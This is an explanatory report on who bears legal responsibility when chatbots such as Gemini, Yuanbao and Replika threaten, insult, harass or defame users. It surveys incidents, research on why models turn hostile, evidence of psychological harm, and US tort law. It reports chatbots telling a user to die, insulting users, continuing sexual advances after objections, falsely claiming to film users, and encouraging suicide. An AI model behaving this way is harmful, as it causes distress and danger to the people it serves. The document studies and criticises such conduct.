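# Who answers for harm when a chatbot threatens, insults or defames its own user

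## What has happened to users, and how does the law assign responsibility?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what its user types or says. Current chatbots run on large language models, systems that have learned from enormous quantities of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Most of their replies are civil, but occasionally one contains threats, abuse or false criminal accusations against the user.

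The law has not settled whether anyone owes compensation to a user whom a chatbot threatens, insults or defames. The question is awkward because the law on harmful speech developed around human speakers, who have motives and usually an audience. No human wrote the chatbot's words, which came in answer to something the user typed, and often nobody else saw them.

Each chatbot has a developer, the company that trains the underlying model, and a deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. They may be the same company. This report uses "vendor" for either one where the difference does not matter.

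### Three incidents

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about old age. The AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query* dates the incident to 13 November 2024. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* quotes one of his questions, which was about "current challenges for older adults in terms of making income after retirement". After he asked Gemini to verify a fact, it replied with a message that began "This is for you, human", called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* printed the message in full.

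Reddy says that he did nothing to provoke this. Outsiders could check because Gemini lets users share a conversation by link, and a Vice reporter who read this one found "absolutely no lead-up whatsoever". Some people on Reddit still suspected a trick, such as planted instructions or an altered output. CBS News asked Google whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply, but Google did not answer. The evidence favours Reddy but does not completely rule out a trick.

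Google told the broadcaster that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is a poor description of the message, which consisted of short, grammatical sentences addressed to the user. In a second statement, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google described an apparently isolated incident and said it was working to disable further sharing or continuation of the conversation. That step would limit the spread of one transcript without changing the model.

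The second incident happened in China at the start of January 2026. A user with the handle Jianghan was debugging code with Yuanbao, a chatbot that Tencent has built into its messaging app WeChat. The code was for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). Yuanbao's replies included "get lost" and "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself." The Star's *It's HAL out there* reported that this happened twice within two hours. Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording.

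Tencent apologised under the post, blamed a "low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and promised an internal investigation. It had also checked its logs and found that "the user did nothing wrong to trigger this response" (Li, 2026, *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*). Tencent said the same check ruled out a popular theory that an exasperated employee had typed the insults.

About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve (16 February 2026), a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a greeting image. He disliked the early versions and gave about five commands in all. He said none of them contained a forbidden word or a suggestive phrase. According to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), the first images were poor but harmless, but the last one had a vulgar insult about his mother in place of the wish for a smooth career. Tencent apologised again,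 this time blaming abnormal output "when processing multi-turn dialogues" (conversations with several exchanges), and said it had urgently corrected the problem. It did not blame the man, though the evidence that his prompts were innocent depends more on his own word than it does in Jianghan's case.

### Threats, insults and false statements

These outputs differ in kind, and the differences matter because separate bodies of law govern them.

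Gemini's message to Reddy falls under threats and incitement to self-harm. It urged him to die but did not say that anyone would hurt him, so strictly it was not much of a threat, though headlines called it one. The relevant law covers threats and the infliction of mental distress and, where a user acts on such a message, injury and wrongful death.

Both Yuanbao replies were insults. *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* recounts a milder one from the chatbot's first days in 2023, when it told someone who doubted its accuracy that they had "not been a good user". A reply can also insult someone without using rude words. In May 2026 the Chinese accounting app Feiya compared clothes that a user had bought for their father to funeral attire, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026).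 Swearing is not always insulting. The ChatGPT reply that opens TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* used an obscenity about a television character. Repeated or sexual hostility can amount to harassment, which users of the companion app Replika have reported. American law seldom compensates people for a single insult, while German law makes insult a crime.

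False statements of fact about the user fall under different rules. ChatGPT produced a story for a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, in which he had murdered two of his sons. Defamation law protects reputation against such statements, and European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Unlike insults, these statements can be proved untrue with evidence, such as police records in Holmen's case. No evidence could disprove "a stain on the universe", so defamation law would not help Reddy, however cruel the message was. If a single reply contains both an insult and a falsehood, both sets of rules apply.

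### How a text predictor turns hostile

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The program draws one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. A hostile reply can result whenever hostile words have some probability and the program happens to draw them. The first rude phrase becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes further rudeness more likely. This may be why the Gemini message ran on for ten sentences.

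The hostile words come from the training text. Developers gather much of it from the internet, and *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) notes that text collected this way inevitably includes hate speech and offensive language. Models also tend to match the tone of their prompts. In the tests of *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), models such as Mistral 7B and LLaMa 3.1 answered toxic prompts with toxic text at probabilities above 98%, while for clean prompts the probability was below 5% for some models. Tone matching explains a good deal of chatbot abuse, but it does not explain these three incidents very well, because the prompts were, as far as anyone can tell, clean.

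Developers counter the raw material with post-training, a later stage that teaches the model to write as a particular character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. They concluded that post-training ties models to the assistant only loosely. Assigning another character can weaken that tie further. When prompts told the models to adopt a malign persona, they gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. A deployer can also assign a character, through standing instructions that the user does not see. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely to comply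 with harmful requests, though the gap narrowed as the conversation went on. In these experiments, "harmful" mostly means helping with something dangerous, which is a different failure from abusing the user, and no public evidence suggests that an assigned character caused the Gemini or Yuanbao replies.

A model can also drift out of character without being asked. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) in which a LLaMA model conversing with itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. Microsoft had noticed something similar in a live product. It reported in a February 2023 post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone.

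But drift depends heavily on the topic. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models drifted far from the assistant persona in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, but hardly at all when helping with coding or writing. Drift is therefore a weak explanation for Jianghan's case, an ordinary coding session. The experiments cannot rule it out, though, because they used simulated users and none of the most advanced models.

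*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the New Year's Eve case. The researchers gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible, and rejected each answer over several turns, while another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. The mean score of Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. A man who keeps sending back a greeting card applies a milder form of the same pressure. But the outbursts quoted in the paper are overwhelmingly self-reproach, and the researchers did not test Tencent's models, so the resemblance is suggestive at most.

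Their other findings bear more directly on responsibility, because they suggest that how much distress or frustration a model expresses depends a good deal on how its developer trained it. Before post-training, models from different developers expressed similar levels of distress. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in two rival model families. A short round of further training on 280 pairs of calm and agitated answers cut Gemma's high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%.

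The remaining explanation is chance. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* describes giving several models the same provocative sentence opening 100 times each. LLaMA produced toxic text 27 times and OLMo 3 times, while most of the other prompts never produced any. The same input can therefore produce harmless text on one run and toxic text on another. Even rare abuse can reach users of a large service such as Yuanbao, which tens of millions of people use daily. If a chatbot gave fifty million replies a day and one in ten million were abusive, about five users would receive abuse daily.

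The companies have confirmed little of this. Tencent called the failure a "low-probability anomaly", which describes its frequency but not its cause, though the company's later reference to multi-turn dialogue at least identifies a circumstance. Google offered only the description "non-sensical". Microsoft gave the fullest account, of Bing, but qualified it with "we believe". The rest is conjecture by outsiders. An unnamed analyst cited by Li guessed that Yuanbao had absorbed bad language from programmers' notes in its training data, and the experts in the Tom's Guide article speculated about misread input, failed filters and flawed data.

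None of these mechanisms requires a wish to hurt anyone. Whether models have anything like wishes is a separate, open question. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that training a model to act as a human-like character may lead it to develop internal machinery that emulates emotions. This possibility has limited effect on a lawsuit today, because courts look for the state of mind of a person or a company.

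### Tort: the law of civil wrongs

Reddy told CBS News that if one individual threatened another, there might be repercussions. CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"* quotes him making a different comparison: "If an electrical device starts a fire, these companies are held responsible." The first comparison treats the message as somebody's wrongful act, and the second treats it as a fault in a product. Both lead to tort law, under which a person injured by a civil wrong can claim compensation. The victim, rather than the state, brings the case and usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

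Torts require different levels of fault, the highest being **intent**. In American law, a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about or act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. No one supposes that anybody at Google wanted Reddy to read those words. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, would limit the second form of intent to cases where the defendant knows that harm will reach a particular victim or a small group. A vendor with millions of users may know that some reply will eventually be abusive, but knowing a failure rate is not enough under that rule. Some torts require only recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, and a known failure rate is stronger evidence of recklessness than of intent.

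**Negligence** is carelessness and requires no bad intention. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to someone), that it fell short of that duty, and that the failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The outcome depends heavily on what the company could foresee. Microsoft's post about Bing had been public for 21 months when Gemini produced its message. Tencent is in a worse position over the New Year's Eve incident, because in January it had seen its own chatbot abuse a user and had promised to work on the problem. Chinese law would govern that claim, but under most legal systems a warning makes it harder for a company to argue that the next accident was unforeseeable. A claimant must still name a reasonable precaution that the company omitted, and showing that the model sometimes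 produces such messages does little to identify one.

**Strict liability** does not require proof of carelessness. Legislatures and courts have applied it to a few activities and, most relevant here, to defective products, so the maker of Reddy's electrical device may have to pay however careful it was. Whether a chatbot is a product and whether a cruel sentence is a defect are both disputed. American courts also judge many claims of design defect (a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in one unit) by weighing risks against alternative designs, which makes the test close to negligence.

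Under all three headings the claimant must prove **causation**. This means showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link is not so remote or freakish that a court thinks it unfair to hold the defendant responsible. Fright within a minute of reading "Please die" is easy to connect to the message, but the suicide some weeks later of a user with a long illness would be far harder to connect. In negligence the user must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the message, and the vendor holds the logs and test results that could establish this.

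**Damages** are the money a court awards. They cover medical bills, lost earnings and suffering, and American juries can sometimes add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Reddy described a racing heart and several nights of bad sleep. Lawyers call this pure emotional harm, meaning distress or mental injury without bodily injury or property damage, and courts have long been wary of compensating it. Jianghan lost some time and patience. Even a clear win would bring a user in that position very little, which probably helps explain why lawsuits over insults are scarce.

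### Why nobody can sue the chatbot

Only a legal person can be a defendant, meaning a human being or an organisation to which the law has given that status, such as a company. A chatbot has no such status in any major legal system. It also owns nothing, so a victim could not collect damages from it. A Canadian tribunal addressed a chatbot's legal status in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after the airline's website chatbot misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and held the airline liable.

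The law could make chatbots legal persons, as it already does with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots, but the Commission never proposed one. A common objection is that such a status would mainly help manufacturers, who could point injured people towards a defendant without assets. A legislature could require each electronic person to carry insurance, but the companies would still pay the premiums, and it is hard to see what the user would gain.

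So the loss falls on the developer, the deployer or the user. Google is both developer and deployer of Gemini. The developer is less clear for Yuanbao, because Tencent offers a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, alongside its own Hunyuan. Tencent's apology, as quoted by The Star, refers only to "the model". The user bears the loss if no claim succeeds, and may bear part of it if they provoked the reply or signed away the right to complain. In January, Tencent gave up the argument that its user had provoked the reply when it reported what its logs showed. Google has not publicly accused Reddy of anything.

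## How badly do hostile messages from a machine hurt people?

Courts are generally more willing to compensate purely emotional harm when it is more serious. They are most willing to compensate diagnosable injury, which is a psychiatric condition that a clinician would recognise, such as depression. They are less willing to compensate lasting distress, which continues for days or weeks and disturbs sleep, work or relationships, and least willing to compensate momentary upset, which is anger or fright that fades within hours. However, researchers know most about momentary upset, because it is much easier to produce and measure than the other two.

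### What Replika users reported

The largest published collection of hostile chatbot messages comes from Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017. Its users create a character to serve as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. An excerpt is typically a screenshot of a few exchanges and the user's post about it.

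Two researchers read samples of this material and listed 13 harmful behaviours. They then independently coded 400 new items and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa was above 0.67 in every category, which is acceptable but not impressive. Altogether they coded 2,000 items and found harmful behaviour in 454. OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified the other 33,390. Its kappa against the human coders was 0.66 on the first 2,000 items, and 0.75 when the researchers rechecked 30 of its positive findings in each category.

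The final count was 10,371 harmful items, or 29.3% of the collection. The human coders had found harm in only about 23% of a random sample, so GPT-4o probably labelled items harmful more readily than they did. Of the 10,314 items in the paper's breakdown, 16.3% were sexual misconduct, 8% were physical aggression and 6.4% (658 items) were verbal abuse, such as "You're worthless" and "You're a failure".

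The categories are broad. Verbal abuse includes insults aimed at people other than the user, and physical aggression includes a reply that approved of hitting the user's brother with a belt. Most of the physical aggression took place in role-play, where user and chatbot act out a story together. The researchers also counted replies that could lead to harm, even if the user showed no distress. They did not measure what happened to the users afterwards.

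Verbal abuse makes up about 1.9% of all 35,390 excerpts. Neither this figure nor the 6.4% measures the chance of abuse in a Replika conversation, because users chose which screenshots to post. They contributed about three and a half excerpts each, from conversations that may have run to thousands of messages, and people tend to share what shocked or amused them. Some deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot. In one popular challenge, users handed Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. These habits probably inflate the figures, although a badly hurt user might also delete the app and post nothing. The data end in March 2023, so they don't show how current models behave.

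Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role in each kind of exchange by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a "perpetrator" if it starts the behaviour and carries it out, for instance by insulting the user, and an "instigator" if it introduces something harmful for the user to do, such as taking drugs. When the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a "facilitator" if it joins in or helps, and an "enabler" if it only approves or fails to object.

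Zhang and colleagues see the highest degree of responsibility when the chatbot is the perpetrator, and they want developers to answer for it. When it is an instigator, they trace its behaviour to the developer's design choices. When it is a facilitator or enabler, they suggest that the company may be liable for inadequate safeguards. The scheme has no legal force, but it separates cases in which a company could plausibly blame the user from those in which it could not. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy and Yuanbao's insults to Jianghan would both count as perpetrator cases.

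Role-play is harder to classify. In one exchange, the user typed that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika narrated shooting them in the head. The user had started the scene, but Replika introduced the violence. The paper gives no count of items by role, so readers cannot tell how often Replika was the perpetrator.

App store reviews also describe users' experience of Replika. For *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from the US Google Play store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to select those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. Two people coded 500 reviews for complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.994). GPT-3.5, which agreed with them fairly well (0.799 on a related measure), then searched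 the whole set and flagged 1,040 reviews. The human coders rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users complained that the sexual behaviour continued, often after they had objected. Another 106 (13.2%) described unwanted photos or requests for photos, and 85 (10.6%) described controls that failed, such as downvoting a reply, typing "stop" or choosing a non-romantic relationship. In 93 reviews (11.6%), users complained that the flirtation led to a sales pitch for a subscription. Many of the rest were too vague to classify.

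The reactions ranged from discomfort and disgust to fear. One reviewer reported numerous panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot said it would chase them. Another had installed Replika to cope with anxiety and wrote that it had "traumatized" them. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that such reactions mirror those of people harassed online by other humans. The emotions are similar, but the researchers did not count how many reviewers reported panic or trauma, and they acknowledge that short reviews reveal little about deeper or long-term effects.

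The timing of the complaints may matter more for the question of fault. Complaints of harassment peaked at 2.97% of reviews in December 2022, when the app introduced erotic selfies from male characters, and fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features early in 2023. Press coverage at the time may have affected what people wrote about, but the pattern suggests that users' exposure to unwanted advances depended heavily on which features the company had switched on.

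### Experiments on exclusion and insult

Complaints cannot show how a person would have felt without the hostile message. Experiments provide better evidence because they assign the bad treatment at random. The longest-running experiments of this kind exclude participants rather than insult them. In Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch, each participant plays with two others. Some participants receive the ball throughout the game, while others receive it once or twice and then never again.

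Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, looked for conditions under which being excluded from a game would stop hurting. In their first study, they convinced some participants that the other players were a computer. Exclusion lowered these participants' sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much as it did for those who believed they were playing with people. The second study also varied whether participants were told that the other players were following a script. Exclusion hurt about as much even when the other player was supposedly a computer following instructions. It also caused anger, according to the summary in *Mobile Health Interventions*.

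The participants felt bad about being left out even though they knew that nobody meant it. This weakens an argument vendors might make, that a sensible person shrugs off hostility from a machine because there is no intent behind it. But being left out of a ball game for a few minutes is much milder than being told "Please die". Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder (2022) pointed out in *Social pain by non-social agents* that earlier work had left it unclear whether exclusion by a computer and exclusion by a human have similar effects beyond the first reaction. In their own research, they found that exclusion provoked punishment even when the source was a computer.

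Fewer researchers have tested insults directly. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model was either polite or rude, and Ludlage told participants that they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person. The rude version was dismissive and argumentative, but its instructions ruled out slurs, threats and hateful content. Afterwards participants rated 12 emotions from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores; "negative feeling" combines the six unpleasant emotions.

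| What participants believed | Tone | Participants | Anger | Irritability | Negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | Polite | 35 | 1.49 | 2.14 | 1.75 |
| Talking to a chatbot | Rude | 25 | 2.64 | 3.44 | 2.65 |
| Talking to a person | Polite | 24 | 1.58 | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Talking to a person | Rude | 20 | 3.65 | 4.15 | 3.20 |

Rudeness clearly made people feel worse under both labels. The gap in negative feeling between the rude and polite versions was 0.90 points for people who thought they were talking to a chatbot and 1.41 for those who thought it was a person. The overall difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but a study with groups of 20 to 35 people could easily miss a moderate difference, so Ludlage's conclusion that the partner's supposed identity did not affect participants' emotions is too strong. The label did make a significant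 difference for anger alone, but anger was one of 12 emotions, and a combined test of all 12 found no significant effect.

A rude chatbot probably upsets people somewhat less than a rude person does, but considerably more than a polite chatbot does. The written comments fit this. Several people who knew they were talking to a chatbot found its rudeness funny or "sassy", while those who thought they were talking to a person more often felt attacked.

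In *Shame or Anger?* (2026), an experiment with employees, those who received negative feedback on their performance from an AI system reported less shame than those who received it from a leader (2.88 against 3.57 on average) but slightly more anger (2.25 against 2.05). Ludlage found the opposite for anger. Perhaps people accept criticism from a boss as part of the job and resent it from software, whereas in a casual chat nobody has a right to be rude. The lower shame is easier to understand, because shame depends partly on caring what the critic thinks.

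These experiments mostly measure how people feel during the encounter or shortly after it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and rated how angry they had felt immediately after its reply. Such designs are good at detecting momentary upset, but they cannot show whether anyone was still upset a week later. Ethics boards would not let researchers subject people to abuse severe enough to test for lasting effects.

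### Lasting distress and diagnosable injury

The best figures on how long the harm lasts come from *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024), a survey in which people with experience of mental health problems described occasions when a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Of the 290 occasions analysed, 70% involved ChatGPT and 51% interfered with the person's daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34.1% of cases, a few weeks in 27.6%, and up to a year or more in 7.6% (about 22 cases).

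The researchers admitted only participants who said that a chatbot had already harmed them, so these percentages do not measure how often chatbots harm people. The accounts also depend on memory and cover 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including irrelevant answers and biased information as well as demeaning remarks. Chandra and colleagues do show that some people attribute weeks of distress to a chatbot's words. Reddy's racing heart was a momentary upset, but his several nights of bad sleep count as mild lasting distress.

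There is almost no evidence that hostile messages cause diagnosable injury. Reviewers who write "panic attacks" or "traumatized" are using everyday language, and no clinician assessed them for the research. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual reserves post-traumatic stress disorder for people exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Symptoms must also last more than a month, so a cruel message will rarely qualify. Adjustment disorder is a better fit, since it covers a reaction to an identifiable source of stress that is out of proportion or seriously disrupts the person's life. A clinician would still have to separate the effect of the message from everything else that was going wrong at the time.

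Zhang and colleagues mention users who died after conversations with chatbots, including a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had formed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and a man who died in 2023 after a chatbot on the app Chai encouraged him to take his own life. These deaths show how serious the harm can be, but they are poor evidence about insults, because the boy's case, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, centered on his attachment to the chatbot and the man's on the chatbot's encouragement.

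### Who appears most vulnerable

People who come to a chatbot for comfort seem the most vulnerable to harm. In the Replika reviews, 39 people said they had wanted a friend or therapist and got sexual advances, and 24 said the advances had spoiled the support they were looking for. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that because such users depend on the app, they may put up with behaviour that would drive others away.

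Users who believe what the chatbot tells them are also vulnerable. Some reviewers wrote that Replika had claimed to be watching or filming them through their cameras. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute these claims to hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, but the reviewers' fear was real. Other reviewers became convinced that employees were typing the messages. If Ludlage's anger result holds up, that belief would make abuse more upsetting.

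The evidence on children is thin. Only 21 of the 800 reviewers identified themselves as minors, at least one of them still in elementary school. They expressed disgust more often than fear, which might mean that they were coping well or that frightened children do not write reviews. There is good reason to worry that people with a history of mental illness are hurt more than others, but no one has measured a difference. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues reported that a chatbot had given potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. Everyone in that survey had experience of mental health problems, so it cannot show whether they fare worse than other users.

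### How often current chatbots abuse their users

No public study appears to have measured how often current chatbots abuse users who have done nothing to provoke them. In the nearest recent research, on provoked hostility, Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper exposed ChatGPT to heated arguments and found that it could return the hostility and eventually go further, according to Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*. When a person threatened violence over a parking dispute, the model responded with sarcasm about how tough they were. Overall, it was less impolite than the humans, Euronews (2026) reported. OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations came from GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers.

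Unprovoked abuse is hard to measure because it is probably very rare. If one reply in ten million is abusive, as supposed earlier, a random sample of a million replies would contain no abuse about nine times out of ten. A sample of 30 million would contain about three abusive replies, and finding them would require software. If that software wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, it would also produce about 30,000 false alarms. People would then have to read the flagged conversations from the beginning to see whether the user had provoked the reply.

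A vendor with a large service has enough conversations to attempt this, if its privacy promises allow it. Outside researchers usually have to rely on what users choose to publish.

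## Can a user sue over a threat or an insult?

A user in the United States can sue over a chatbot's threat or insult but will probably lose under current law. The exceptions are likely to involve serious harm and a company that chose the chatbot's abusive behaviour or knowingly tolerated it.

If Vidhay Reddy had sued Google over the message telling him to die, he could have tried assault, intentional infliction of emotional distress, the criminal laws on threats and harassment, and negligence. The details vary by state. California's rules matter a good deal because Google and OpenAI are headquartered there and many users have sued there.

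### Assault

A person commits the tort of assault by intentionally making someone expect an imminent harmful or offensive contact, for instance by raising a fist, even if no blow follows. Words alone are rarely enough. A phone call from another city threatening to break the listener's legs next week may be a crime, but it is not this tort.

Gemini has no body, and its message did not say that anyone would touch Reddy, so the claim fails before a court considers intent. The claim would be stronger against a model that controlled a machine near the user, such as a household robot. Being watched through a camera, as some Replika reviewers feared they were, is not contact either.

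### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

The tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress fits a cruel message better. Section 46 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts imposes liability on anyone who "by extreme and outrageous conduct intentionally or recklessly causes severe emotional harm". In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), the UK Supreme Court surveyed American law and counted 45 states that had accepted an earlier version with the same meaning.

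Courts apply a very high standard for outrageous conduct. The earlier Restatement excluded "mere insults", and according to the current commentary, the rule covers "a very small slice of human behaviour". Yuanbao's "get lost" plainly falls short of that standard. "Please die", sent without provocation to a student doing homework, is more likely to meet it. A person who sent those words to someone they knew was suicidal would probably meet the standard, but nothing in the reports suggests that Reddy had told Gemini he was vulnerable.

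Repeated sexual advances from a companion app may come closer to the conduct judges are used to calling outrageous. Chamallas (2009) observed that courts applying this tort routinely judge the conduct of sexual harassers, stalkers and abusive partners. Ten of the thirteen illustrations in the Restatement commentary that she examined involved sexual or reproductive misconduct. But states differ on this. Under Florida law, obscene comments and invitations to have sex are not outrageous enough by themselves.

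The distress must also be severe. In *Hughes v. Pair* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a woman's anxiety, upset stomach and agitation after a man's crude sexual remarks were not severe enough. Reddy's racing heart and several nights of bad sleep look much the same. Some people in the survey by Chandra and colleagues reported weeks of disrupted life, which would make a stronger case, and a diagnosis would help further.

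Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found only one substantive US ruling on harm by a chatbot. In that case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that outrageous conduct under Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, whereas the boy had used the app only on his phone and other devices. She added that any outrageous conduct was directed at him, and that his mother had not been present.

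A user who sues over messages they personally received does not face the objection that they were absent. The contact requirement would defeat almost every claim against a chatbot, but the Restatement does not include it and courts in other states need not adopt it. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the point.

Living users have brought similar claims. Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm he attributes to ChatGPT, and his complaint includes emotional distress claims, according to Tech Observer. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit filed on 4 November on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. Her lawyers allege that Gemini convinced her she had severe psychological disorders and helped her plan her suicide. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that plaintiffs'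 lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.

These suits mostly concern chatbots that agreed too readily or encouraged self-harm, not insults. They may still produce the first rulings on what a company must have known or intended to be liable. Moen reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

### Threat and harassment statutes

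Threats are crimes almost everywhere, but the state prosecutes them, and a conviction does not usually pay the victim much. The criminal definitions also fit chatbots badly. California's threat statute covers threats to commit a crime that would kill or seriously injure someone, made with the specific intent that the listener take them as threats. Gemini's message expressed a wish for Reddy to die but did not threaten to kill him.

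In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the prosecution in a threats case must prove that the speaker's own state of mind was at least reckless. But when a model produces the words and no employee sees them, there is no speaker who could have been reckless.

Harassment and stalking laws usually require repeated behaviour. Michigan, where Reddy lives, lets stalking victims sue for damages, but the stalker must have acted wilfully and more than once, with a continuity of purpose. A single message is not enough. A companion app that sends threats every evening would meet the repetition requirement, but the user would still have to show that somebody acted wilfully.

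Laws against encouraging suicide most closely fit the words "Please die". According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, four of the California suits against OpenAI use the state's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide to argue negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. One of the four concerns Zane Shamblin, who died after talking with ChatGPT for about four hours. According to McGuireWoods (2025), his parents' complaint attributes the deliberate encouragement to OpenAI's design of the chatbot. That argument needs evidence about the designers' aims. It would be of little use to Reddy, since no one has reported that he harmed himself.

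### Nobody meant it

The hardest element to prove is state of mind. If a human employee on a Google help desk had typed the message to Reddy, the employee would have had the necessary intent. Google might then have had to pay as the employer, provided the employee was acting in the course of the job. With Gemini, nobody involved has that intent, because the law does not treat the model as having a mind and nobody at Google knew about the message until after it had appeared on Reddy's screen.

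Reddy could point instead to the deliberate decision by Google's staff to release a chatbot they knew would sometimes misbehave. But few judges would call that outrageous, since every developer does it. So even if the message was outrageous, Reddy may not be able to show a single act that was both outrageous and intended. California adds a further obstacle. Its Supreme Court held in *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991) that the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff, or take place in front of a plaintiff whose presence the defendant knows about, and Google's staff had presumably never heard of Reddy.

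A user could try to get round this by arguing that earlier incidents show the company was reckless. Broadly, a company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and fails to take a precaution that requires so little effort, compared with the danger, that the failure shows indifference. Tencent knew of the January insults before the New Year's Eve one. Google has publicly acknowledged that its models can fail in conversations about self-harm. After Joel Gavalas sued the company in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, whose delusions Gemini had allegedly fed (O'Brien, 2026), a Google spokesperson said the models "generally perform well" in such conversations but are "not perfect", according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*.

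That statement helps a plaintiff less than it might seem to. It admits knowledge of a risk, but the spokesperson also said that Google devotes significant resources to the problem, which is evidence against indifference. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that a company ignored an inexpensive fix. In the experiment by Soligo and colleagues, brief retraining made Gemma's responses calmer, which suggests that such fixes sometimes exist, though the researchers did not test threats or insults against users.

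Notice about a particular person would be stronger still. Hebert alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025. A company that ignores a user's own reports that its chatbot is abusing them can no longer say it knew only a failure rate.

Intent is easier to find when a company designs an abusive persona. A company that instructs a model to humiliate the user has chosen the hostility, even if it doesn't know the exact words in advance. But it may have meant to entertain, and intending to mock someone is different from intending to cause severe distress. To decide what the company intended, a court would probably look at the standing instructions, the marketing and the company's response to complaints. When another user wrote the persona, as on sites that host homemade characters, any intent belongs first to that person and not to the company.

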